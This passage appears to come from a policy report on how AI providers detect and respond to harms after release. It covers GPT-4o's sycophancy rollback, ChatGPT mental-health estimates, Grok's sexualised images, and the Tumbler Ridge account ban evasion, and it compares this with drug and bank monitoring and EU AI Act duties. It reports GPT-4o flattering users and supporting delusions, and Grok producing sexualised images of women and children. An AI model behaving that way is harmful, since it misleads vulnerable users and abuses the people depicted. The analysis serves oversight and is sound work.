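Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

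OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the company's mistake. Staff monitored early use and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The first correction came three days after the release began, and the rollback was complete after about five.

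Users probably noticed the problem at least as early as OpenAI did. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the rollback followed widespread complaints, including that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI's monitoring relied partly on user feedback.

Before the release, OpenAI had tested the model on prepared questions, asked experts to talk to it and tried it on a small number of users. The model did well on the prepared tests, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some experts thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The users in the trial seemed to like the model, and OpenAI followed their judgement.

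The trial was badly suited to finding this fault because it measured success partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that had learned to please users would score well on them. OpenAI had also added a new training signal based on such ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. A provider that monitors a released model through satisfaction ratings can miss sycophancy for the same reason.

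OpenAI said the restored version gave more balanced answers, which is plausible because users already knew how it behaved, but it published no measurements of sycophancy from before or after the rollback. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good, and to announce small updates more openly.

This problem was easy to correct because OpenAI ran the app itself, the faulty version was only days old, and the previous one was still available. The change was also abrupt enough for users to compare the model with what they remembered from the week before. If the model had become a little more flattering each month for a year, they would have had no clear point of comparison, and there might have been no recent version worth restoring.

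### ChatGPT users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious mental distress or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. People outside the company had already drawn attention to individual cases, although OpenAI may have known more than it disclosed. In August, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. That same month, OpenAI wrote that its systems had sometimes not behaved as intended in sensitive situations and that it needed to strengthen its safeguards in long conversations.

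OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains both the estimates and the results of a correction. The company worked with more than 170 clinicians to define good and bad answers, retrained the model and moved some sensitive conversations to safer models. It then compared the new version of GPT-5 with the version of 15 August. The clinicians also compared it with the older GPT-4o:

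| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Fall in undesired answers in ordinary use | Fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Acceptable answers on hard test cases, old and new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

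Even a small percentage of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people. City AM's *ChatGPT* converted 0.07% into about 560,000 people a week, which implies 800 million weekly users. On the same basis, 0.15% is 1.2 million. These groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since many people may turn to it because they are already unwell.

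The estimates are also uncertain because the events are rare, and OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change them considerably. Its announcement contains no error rates for the detectors. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.03% of users, and OpenAI had not corrected for this, false alarms would make up more than two-fifths of the 0.07% of users it reported as showing possible signs of psychosis or mania.

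The correction reduced unacceptable answers on all three measurements, but by very different amounts. On the hard test cases about psychosis and mania, unacceptable answers fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of almost 90%. The reduction was 65% in ordinary use and 39% in the clinicians' assessment. Some of the difference arises because the clinicians compared GPT-5 with a different model and judged different conversations. Any two clinicians gave the same verdict on an answer only 71% to 77% of the time.

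OpenAI did not disclose how often undesired answers still occurred in ordinary use, which a regulator would need to know to estimate how many people still receive them. Suppose that each of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning had one such conversation a week. If undesired answers had fallen by 65% from 10% of conversations, 42,000 people a week would still receive one. If they had fallen from 1%, the number would be 4,200.

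Clinicians helped to design OpenAI's upgrade, and it improved every published measure, so City AM's headline calling it "an illusion of care" is too harsh. But OpenAI wrote the definitions, ran the detectors and chose which results to publish. It also measured only the model's answers, so the results don't show whether a better answer leads someone to call a helpline or whether that person closes the app and does nothing. To find out, researchers would have to follow up with users who agreed to take part.

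The correction took about seven weeks, counting from the August version to the early October one, but OpenAI had known about the underlying risks for longer. It added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. It also warned that later measurements might not be comparable with these, because its definitions and methods would change. To show progress over several years, a provider would need to keep at least one measure fixed or apply the old and new methods to the same conversations.

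### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly from its own X account. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini.

The people in the pictures and other users drew attention to the problem. On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported their complaints and a post from Grok's account admitting "lapses in safeguards". The chatbot's account is not a reliable source for what the company knew. Two days later, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) provided a first measurement, finding that 53% of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing.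 X first restricted the feature on 8 January, three days after that measurement was published.

Two larger estimates followed on 22 January. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported their own analysis for the *New York Times* and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group:

| | *New York Times* | CCDH |
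|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000 from late December to early January |
| Method | Two AI models, with manual checks of a selection | AI-assisted classification |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men or children |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million in nine days | About 3 million in eleven days |

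The estimates differ mainly because they count different things. CCDH included men and children, as well as images of people in underwear or swimwear. In both estimates, sexualised images made up a large share of Grok's output, so false alarms mattered much less than they do for rare events. Even if a detector wrongly flagged 5% of the other images, correcting for that would still leave an estimate in the millions.

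CCDH's estimate for children is less precise because it is based on only 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, which CCDH extrapolated to about 23,000. Sampling error gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, even if CCDH classified every image correctly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. However, 23,000 is CCDH's central estimate, not a minimum, and not every sexualised image necessarily meets the legal definition of abuse material.

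Eight days after the surge began, X first limited image generation on Grok's X account to users who paid for certain features, which greatly reduced the number of images. About a week later, X said it would no longer let anyone use that account to put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues then found that Grok ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions didn't apply to Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January.

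xAI owned X, so the same company developed the model, built it into a product and published the results, and could have counted everything itself. Lack of access to data therefore cannot explain the delay. xAI also did not need a sophisticated detector. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, a fourteenfold increase. Anyone looking at a sample of a few hundred would have seen what many of them showed.

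xAI did not answer the reporters' questions, so it is not publicly known what its staff noticed or when. The company had a commercial reason not to act quickly. On 6 January, X's head of product celebrated record activity on the site without mentioning the images. This case therefore provides less evidence about detection than about incentives, which can lead a provider to let a problem grow even when it has all the information it needs.

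Outsiders could measure the problem only because Grok posted the images in public. They could not measure the images that people made in the app. Even public data can be hard to obtain. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into sexualised images on the network. Musk also sued CCDH in 2023 over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January.

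Official investigations took much longer than the measurements. In October, Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator, was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation. In December, as an EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect, Vergnolle described the European Commission's investigation as a test of whether the EU could enforce the rules it already had.

### Tumbler Ridge and the decision to alert police

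On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the company's systems for detecting misuse, including the planning of violence, had found the account in June 2025.

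OpenAI noticed a warning sign long before the attack. About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police and decided against it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Fortune (2026). OpenAI's policy for telling the police required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted by Seek Your Sounds, and the company concluded the account did not meet this standard. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting. British Columbia's government says company representatives did not mention the account at a prearranged meeting with provincial officials the day after the attack.

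The ban also failed. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the shooter had got past the systems meant to stop banned users from returning. OpenAI discovered her second account only after the police had published her name. Even when a ban works on someone who may be planning violence, it not only denies them the model's help but also stops the provider from seeing what they are doing.

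OpenAI announced changes on 26 February, including a direct contact with Canadian police. It said it would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it found the account now, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. Canadian ministers had described a meeting with the company earlier that week as "disappointing". In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town. The province's premier, David Eby, said the apology was necessary but "grossly insufficient". He had already called for a national threshold for when AI companies must report.

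The decision looks obviously wrong in hindsight, but a reporting rule has to work for all the accounts that reviewers see, and most of those belong to people who will never hurt anyone. Suppose reviewers confirm 20,000 accounts a year with worrying conversations about violence, and ten of the account holders will attack someone. If the provider reports every account, the police receive 2,000 reports for each attacker. If a stricter rule produces 200 reports that include four of the attackers, the police receive 50 reports for each attacker included, but none about the other six.

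False reports to the police can do harm. OpenAI said that it avoids excessive enforcement because a visit from the police can be distressing. A visit can also be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis, and people who fear one may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts that they want help with. But a report need not lead to a visit. The police may know whether the person owns a gun or has threatened anyone before, which the provider usually can't find out. An ambiguous conversation may be alarming when combined with that information.

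The word "imminent" made OpenAI's old standard particularly strict. Someone who plans an attack months ahead may never mention a date, and a provider that waits for one may never report them. A standard based on how credible and serious the threat is would catch more of these people but also produce more false reports. The provider could reduce the harm from false reports by sending less certain cases to a specialised unit that checks them against other records before police visit anyone.

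OpenAI says it would now report the account, but this does not show that its new policy is better, because anyone can write a rule that would have caught one known attacker. To judge the policy, the public would need to know how many accounts OpenAI refers to the police, how many of those the police consider dangerous, and what happens to people who are wrongly reported. Nobody can know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting.

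### Detection by providers and by outsiders

In these five cases, who noticed a problem first depended largely on where it could be seen. Anthropic and OpenAI found misuse and violent conversations in records that outsiders could not read. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery because they experienced it, and anyone with access to X could see Grok's pictures. Outsiders also helped to find hidden activity when part of it became public, as in the Central African Republic. Providers therefore need both internal monitoring and outside reports, because without those reports they will miss problems that their own systems were not designed to find.

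Detecting a problem also does not guarantee that anyone will fix it. OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts about GPT-4o, and its employees discussed the Tumbler Ridge account without alerting the police. X restricted Grok only after days of public complaints. In each case, someone had relevant information early, and the outcome depended on who had the authority and motive to act on it.

Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations it has published (78%) without a tip. These nine are a selection of known operations, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate, the share of all operations that a provider finds. Nobody knows how many operations went unnoticed, and the number that Anthropic discovered but did not publish is also unknown.

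A provider could estimate how many operations it has missed by comparing its findings with those of an independent search, as ecologists do to count animals they cannot all see. Suppose a provider finds 40 operations and outside investigators, searching separately, find ten, of which four are also on the provider's list. If the outsiders' ten are typical of all operations, the provider has found about 40%, and there are about 100 in total. But the searches are not independent, because companies and investigators exchange tips. Outsiders also tend to find operations that have reached the public, while a provider may stop others before they publish anything.

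A provider could get a more useful figure by letting independent testers run harmless mock operations through ordinary accounts without telling the staff who look for misuse. The share the staff found would be a true detection rate, but only for operations like those the testers thought of.

The largest gap in this evidence is defects in deployers' products. Four of the five cases took place in a provider's own app or social network, and the fifth, the operations on Claude, was deliberate misuse. In no case did a provider pool records from many businesses and find an innocent error, like the misread decimal comma, recurring across their products. Pooled records should help most with such errors, but the published cases don't show whether providers have fixed many of them without telling anyone or haven't looked for them.

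## What monitoring duties have achieved for medicines and banks

The public record of AI monitoring covers only a few years, and much of it comes from cases that providers chose to publish. The law has required drug companies and banks to watch for harm for decades, so there is more evidence about what those duties achieve. Drug-safety monitoring most resembles looking for a model defect that recurs across many products, and banks' monitoring most resembles looking for coordinated misuse.

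### How a suspected side effect reaches the regulator

Companies usually test a new medicine on a few thousand people before they sell it, so a reaction that affects one patient in 20,000 may appear only afterwards. Doctors and patients who suspect a reaction can tell the manufacturer or the regulator. This is voluntary in the US, but manufacturers must send the regulator the reports they receive, within 15 days if the reaction is serious and the drug's label doesn't mention it.

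The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) opened a new public dashboard of these reports in March 2026. Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*, counted 32.8 million reports in it on its first day, of which the agency had received 2.2 million in 2023. Humira, an arthritis drug, had the most, at about 660,000. The number of reports depends partly on how many people take a drug and how long it has been on sale, so Humira isn't necessarily the most dangerous drug. The database does not reliably record how many people took each drug, so nobody can use it to calculate how often a reaction occurs.

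*Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* (Norén, Donegan and colleagues, 2025) describes how regulators and companies then look for a "signal", information suggesting that a drug may have an effect nobody had linked to it. They check whether the effect is already known and whether the reports have a simpler explanation, such as duplicates or the patient's illness. They then rank the remaining signals and weigh all the evidence on the most important ones before deciding whether to act.

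### The proportional reporting ratio

Because the number of patients is unknown, analysts compare the mix of reports for one drug with the mix for all others. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular reaction, divided by the same share for other drugs. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed the method on UK reports. An invented example shows how it works:

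| | Liver failure | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 2,000 | d = 198,000 | 200,000 |

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = 3% / 1% = 3

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.1 to 4.3. One screening rule flags a reaction if there are at least three reports and the lower end of this interval is above 1, so analysts would look into this drug. They could not conclude that it triples the risk of liver failure, because doctors might, for example, prescribe it mainly to people who already have liver disease.

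The European Medicines Agency (EMA) tested this rule on reports from September 2003 to March 2007. In that period, 405 important reactions were added to the official product information for 191 medicines. According to EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010), the rule would have flagged 54% of them earlier than existing methods did, by almost two and a half years on average. It flagged about 20% later and missed 27%. Staff would have had to assess about seven signals for each early warning, a light burden compared with the false alarms AI classifiers can produce for rare misuse.

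A regulator could use the same ratio for complaints about foundation models. Suppose 400 of 8,000 complaints about a new version concern wrong amounts, compared with 1,000 of 100,000 complaints about other versions. The PRR is 5, which would justify looking for a fault like the misread decimal comma. The calculation requires no logs, so it could work even for open-weight models, whose use nobody can observe centrally. But people who complain would have to say which model they had used, and many wouldn't know.

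### Side effects that nobody reports

Most side effects go unreported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies that compared the reactions found by intensive searching with those that had been reported. The median under-reporting rate was 94%. In hospital studies that looked separately at more serious reactions, the median was still 95%.

*Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites a still influential estimate from 2006 that only 5% to 10% of reactions reach a reporting system. Newer reviews have concentrated on why. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, updated earlier work that had linked under-reporting to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors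 associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, examined why patients don't report. Changing the law can produce more reports, but not necessarily the most useful ones. The German study notes that after new EU rules took effect in 2012, the increase seems to have come mainly from non-serious reports by people who were not health professionals.

If 94% of cases go unreported, each report represents about 17 cases. But the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%, so a report could represent anywhere from about 6 to 50 cases. Under-reporting distorts the PRR less than it distorts a simple count, because the ratio stays the same if people report every kind of reaction at the same low rate.

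Publicity upsets this balance. Suppose news coverage prompts 9,000 reports of heart attacks for the new drug in the example. Its 30 cases of liver failure are now 0.3% of its reports, the PRR falls from 3 to 0.3, and the signal disappears even though the drug harms the liver as much as before.

### Vioxx

Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx from 1999, and more than 80 million people took it. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004 after a trial found that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) estimates from the trial that the drug may have caused 1.3 million serious cardiovascular events. The figure is very rough, since many patients took the drug only when they were in pain.

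Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so when a patient taking Vioxx had one, doctors had little reason to suspect the painkiller. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, searched the World Health Organization's global database of side-effect reports and found that the link with heart attacks passed the statistical threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug's withdrawal. Of the 2,422 reports, 93% were made after the withdrawal about heart attacks that had happened before it. The search covered only three narrowly worded diagnoses and may have missed some early reports. Still, an FDA official acknowledged on the day of the withdrawal that every such system has trouble with very common events, according to Pink Sheet's *Limitations Of FDA's Adverse Event Reporting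 System Highlighted By Vioxx* (2004).

Health records could have revealed the danger much sooner, because doctors record a heart attack whether or not they suspect a drug. Patadia and colleagues studied a network of European databases covering 30 million people. They found that by the third quarter of 2000, the records already showed heart attacks to be 4.5 times as frequent during rofecoxib use as at other times. The method did not correct for other differences, such as users' age and health, and the figure later fell to about 2.

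Moslemzadeh and colleagues did correct for such differences, using UK records. When they compared patients who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar patients who had not, the danger became statistically clear after three years of sales. When they compared each patient's use of the drug just before the event with the same patient's earlier use, two years were enough. The second comparison removes the effect of any constant differences between people, such as their genes.

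*The Tell-Tale Heart* found signs of rofecoxib's heart risk without data on who had taken the drug. Hospital stays for heart attacks at two Boston hospitals were 18.5% higher while both rofecoxib and a similar drug, celecoxib, were on sale, and an unusual peak in admissions disappeared within a month of rofecoxib's withdrawal. Data from two hospitals can't establish a cause, but this kind of evidence might also reveal a slow effect of AI on a population.

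The researchers in all these studies knew what to look for, which nobody would have known in 2000. Earlier detection might not have been enough either. In trial results that the FDA received in June 2000, 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The initial interpretation was that naproxen protected the heart. Graham and colleagues (2005), in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, later found no such protection in Californian health records.

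Scientists urged the FDA to request more safety tests, but the agency asked only for precautions on the label, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. The warning appeared in April 2002. At the time, the FDA could not order a company to change the label of a drug already on sale, and it had limited power to require new studies.

### What active surveillance added

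A law passed in 2007 strengthened both powers and required the FDA to search for risks actively. The agency built the Sentinel System, which analyses insurance claims and covered at least 100 million people when it reached full scale in 2016. Insurers and other partners keep their own records, run the FDA's analysis on them and return summary results. This gives the FDA most of the benefit of pooled data without collecting everyone's medical history. A similar arrangement could suit AI customers that store their own conversations.

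By the FDA's count, 784 analyses since 2016 have contributed to 12 labelling changes, four public safety warnings and one product withdrawal, among other decisions. Analyses that find no danger are also useful, because they can spare patients the loss of a good drug. Missing data is a more serious limitation than the seemingly low yield. Between 2016 and 2024, the FDA judged Sentinel's main analysis system insufficient for 333 of the 579 safety concerns that were public, mostly because insurance claims lacked the necessary information.

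Active surveillance also hasn't replaced reports as the main source of discoveries. Norén and colleagues cite a review of more than 2,400 signals from 1986 to 2019, of which only 2.9% were based on epidemiological data. In most of those cases, researchers had used the data to check a signal that came from elsewhere. Three recent Sentinel studies that searched for unexpected side effects found no new signals. The European project whose data Patadia and colleagues used also found that health records produced more false positives than reports did.

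Reports of suspected side effects and analysis of health records have worked best together. Reports from Israel and the US first drew attention to heart inflammation in young men after mRNA vaccination against COVID-19. Analysts then used health records to confirm the link and measure the risk, and countries quickly adapted their vaccination programmes.

### Customer checks and suspicious activity reports

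Banks have to monitor their customers. Before a US bank opens a personal account, it must obtain the customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify their identity. It then looks for payments that don't fit what it knows about the customer, such as a student who receives dozens of cash deposits and sends the money abroad the same day. If the bank finds no innocent explanation and the transactions total at least $5,000, it must normally file a suspicious activity report (SAR) within 30 days with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. Police and other agencies can search these reports. The bank must not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects the bank from lawsuits over it.

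FinCEN received about 4.6 million SARs from banks and other businesses in the 2023 fiscal year. The UK's National Crime Agency received about 872,000 in the year to March 2024. It is harder to say how many of them investigators use. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017, these institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 SARs. At the median institution, investigators followed up on about 4% of SARs. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that about 10% of reports in the EU led to further investigation.

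The American figure probably understates the reports' value, since investigators can read a SAR without contacting the bank, and the banks behind the survey want lighter duties. By contrast, the main suspect was the subject of a related report in about 87% of the cases that criminal investigators at the US tax agency recommended for prosecution in fiscal years 2022 to 2024. That figure includes reports of large cash transactions, which banks must file even when nothing looks suspicious.

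The low and high percentages can both be true because they have different denominators. If an agency recommends 2,000 prosecutions a year and 1,740 of them have a related report, millions of other reports may still contribute to no case. Neither percentage measures how much crime the system prevents.

A legal duty to monitor does not guarantee that a bank does it properly. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty in the US to conspiring to launder money and agreed to pay about $3 billion. According to the US Justice Department, the bank left 92% of its transaction volume outside automatic monitoring for more than six years, and three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. To find this gap, a regulator would have had to check which transactions the software covered, not just count the reports TD Bank filed.

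### Defensive reports and closed accounts

Banks have a strong reason to report too many customers, because they can be fined for missing a criminal but don't pay for the time investigators lose or the harm to innocent customers. Suppose a report costs a bank €100 and failing to report a criminal leads to a fine of €1 million. The bank saves money on average by reporting anyone with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a criminal. If the fine rises to €10 million, the threshold falls to 1 in 100,000.

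Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, used a mathematical model to show that higher fines for failing to report can leave investigators with less useful information, because banks report weak suspicions along with strong ones. Takáts found the model consistent with US experience, where reports had multiplied as penalties grew, and suggested lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report. Direct proof is scarce, since an outsider can rarely tell whether a bank filed a report out of suspicion or fear of a fine. But regulators recognise the problem, and in October 2025 FinCEN and the US banking regulators reminded banks that no rule requires them to document a decision not to file.

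Banks can also avoid the risk by refusing whole groups of customers, which is known as de-risking. For *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018), the US Government Accountability Office surveyed banks near the Mexican border. It estimated that 80% had limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk, because such customers attracted closer scrutiny from regulators. The US Treasury's *De-Risking Strategy* (2023) found that small money-transfer companies and charities working in dangerous countries were among those most affected. It identified profitability as the main factor, so the monitoring duty is only part of the explanation. Checking a small charity can cost a bank more than it earns from the account.

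This is the best evidence for the concern that a duty to police users would make AI providers overcautious. Regulators could reduce that risk by penalising providers for a poor monitoring process instead of for each missed case.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Both duties work best when companies know what to report, analysts have something to compare it with, somebody can act on the result, and reporting is reasonably safe. Foundation models meet these conditions unevenly:

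| Condition | Medicines | Banks | Foundation models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined event | A diagnosis after taking a drug | A transaction with no apparent lawful purpose | Clear for a wrong amount, vague for flattery or dependence |
| Comparison group | Other drugs, other patients or the same patient earlier | The customer's usual activity and that of similar customers | Other model versions or accounts, if the host keeps records |
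| Authority able to act | Regulator can order a new label or withdraw approval | Police can investigate and courts can freeze money | Provider can repair a hosted model, but nobody can recall downloaded copies |
| Protection for reporting | A report is not an admission that the drug caused harm | Banks are immune from lawsuits over their reports | Varies with the law and the contract |

A drug regulator receives reports of outcomes but often doesn't know how many people took the drug, while a host can count conversations exactly but rarely learns what happened afterwards. Sentinel can link drug use to outcomes because an insurer pays for both the prescription and the hospital stay. No comparable record links a person's conversations with a chatbot to their later health, income or friendships, and creating one would severely invade people's privacy.

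Frequent model changes also make harms harder to trace. Rofecoxib was the same molecule throughout its five years on the market, and even with good records researchers needed about two years of data. Providers often replace a model within months. If a harm takes two years to appear, its victims may have used several versions, and the provider may no longer offer the one responsible. But a host can run randomised comparisons, whereas drug regulators usually have to work with whatever doctors prescribed.

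A drug also has a limited list of approved uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) supports applying much of the FDA's approach to foundation models, including strong powers to demand information and an easy way for users to report serious risks. But it warns that the FDA sometimes depends on the expertise of the industry it oversees. It also warns that the FDA mostly assesses safety in narrow contexts, while a foundation model has no single purpose. Monitoring for medicines is therefore a better guide to an AI product with a specific task, such as summarising patients' notes, than to a general chatbot.

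The main difference between banks and model providers is that a bank has verified its customers' identities. It also sees their transactions. A model provider may know only a user's email address and payment card, and often lacks even those for people who use its model through a deployer's product. Identity checks would make it harder for banned users to return, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did, but would also link millions of innocent people's private questions to their verified names. A provider could require checks only for its most dangerous features, such as advanced help with hacking or biology, so that fewer people would have to give up their anonymity.

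Protection for those who report can also go too far. Stein and colleagues warn that when governments have promised companies full confidentiality, commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety. Bank customers also can't correct a report that nobody is allowed to tell them about. Secrecy makes sense while police investigate a suspected fraud ring, because disclosure could alert the suspects. That reason doesn't apply when a provider reports that its model misread a decimal comma, and the businesses that rely on the model need to know about the error as soon as possible.

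## Legal duties and incentives to monitor

The EU, California, New York and China require some AI companies to watch for certain harms or report them. These rules are much newer than those for drug companies and banks, and most cover fewer kinds of harm. Companies may also have financial reasons to monitor, but liability can discourage them, because a company's own records may help people sue it.

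### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties for providers apply to the most advanced models, which it calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model normally falls into this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can add others. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must test it, protect it against theft and attack, and assess and reduce the systemic risks that its development, release or use may create. The provider must also track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers.

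A systemic risk is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on a model. Many large-scale problems spread this way but don't qualify because they aren't specific to the most advanced models. For example, a misread decimal comma can affect thousands of products, but a much weaker model could make the same mistake, so a provider could reasonably argue that Article 55 doesn't require it to look for the error. Sycophancy might qualify if it harmed public health on a large scale, but someone would first have to collect evidence of that harm.

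Article 55 does not specify how to monitor; the details are in a code that independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, and signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list, but they must still comply with the Act and show it by other means.

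### Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, applies only to models with systemic risk. Measure 3.5 requires providers to monitor these models after release ("post-market monitoring"), mainly to find out whether a systemic risk may have become unacceptable. The results also help providers decide whether to update the Model Report, the safety document they send to the AI Office. Providers must also use their best efforts to collect information for forecasting when their future models will reach higher levels of risk.

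The provider has to gather information about what the model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has. If the provider sells products built on its own model, it must also monitor the model in those products. OpenAI therefore has to monitor its models in ChatGPT, but the code has no equivalent requirement for products that other businesses build.

Measure 3.5 lists eleven example methods, which fall into four groups:

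| Source of information | Methods in the code |
|---|---|
| Users and affected people | End-user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, regular talks with affected groups |
| Outside experts | Rewards for finding faults, community tests and leaderboards, joint research |
| Public traces of use | Software repositories, known malware, forums and social media |
| The provider's own records | Privacy-preserving logs and analysis of metadata, breaches of use restrictions, the model's hidden reasoning |

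Signatories must "take into account" these methods but don't have to use any particular one. Their monitoring only has to be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practices, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practices are whatever the providers of such models accept as working best. If none of them measured prevalence properly, a provider could do as little as its competitors and still claim to follow best practice.

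One of the code's introductory principles makes this harder to argue, because it states that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. But the code sets no minimum sample size, storage period or detection rate. One company might analyse millions of conversations a week, while another relied on a feedback button, a reward scheme and a few employees who read social media. The AI Office would have to decide whether the second company was doing enough. The code also does not specify whether a provider may offer zero data retention for its most capable models, an issue on which Anthropic and OpenAI took different positions in August 2026.

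Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give enough outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including a version with the fewest safety measures, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The measure protects researchers who test models but doesn't give them access to records of how people use those models, so they could not use it to repeat a study like the one of pymetrics' applicants.

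### Reports within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days

Commitment 9 of the code turns Article 55's "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines, which allow exceptions only in exceptional circumstances:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
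| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The period begins when the provider learns of its model's involvement in the incident. A reasonably likely suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The first report covers the dates, the victims, the chain of events and the provider's response. The provider must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution and must include the root cause and any related patterns that the provider found through monitoring, such as near misses. Signatories can combine several similar incidents in one report, which suits harms that recur across products.

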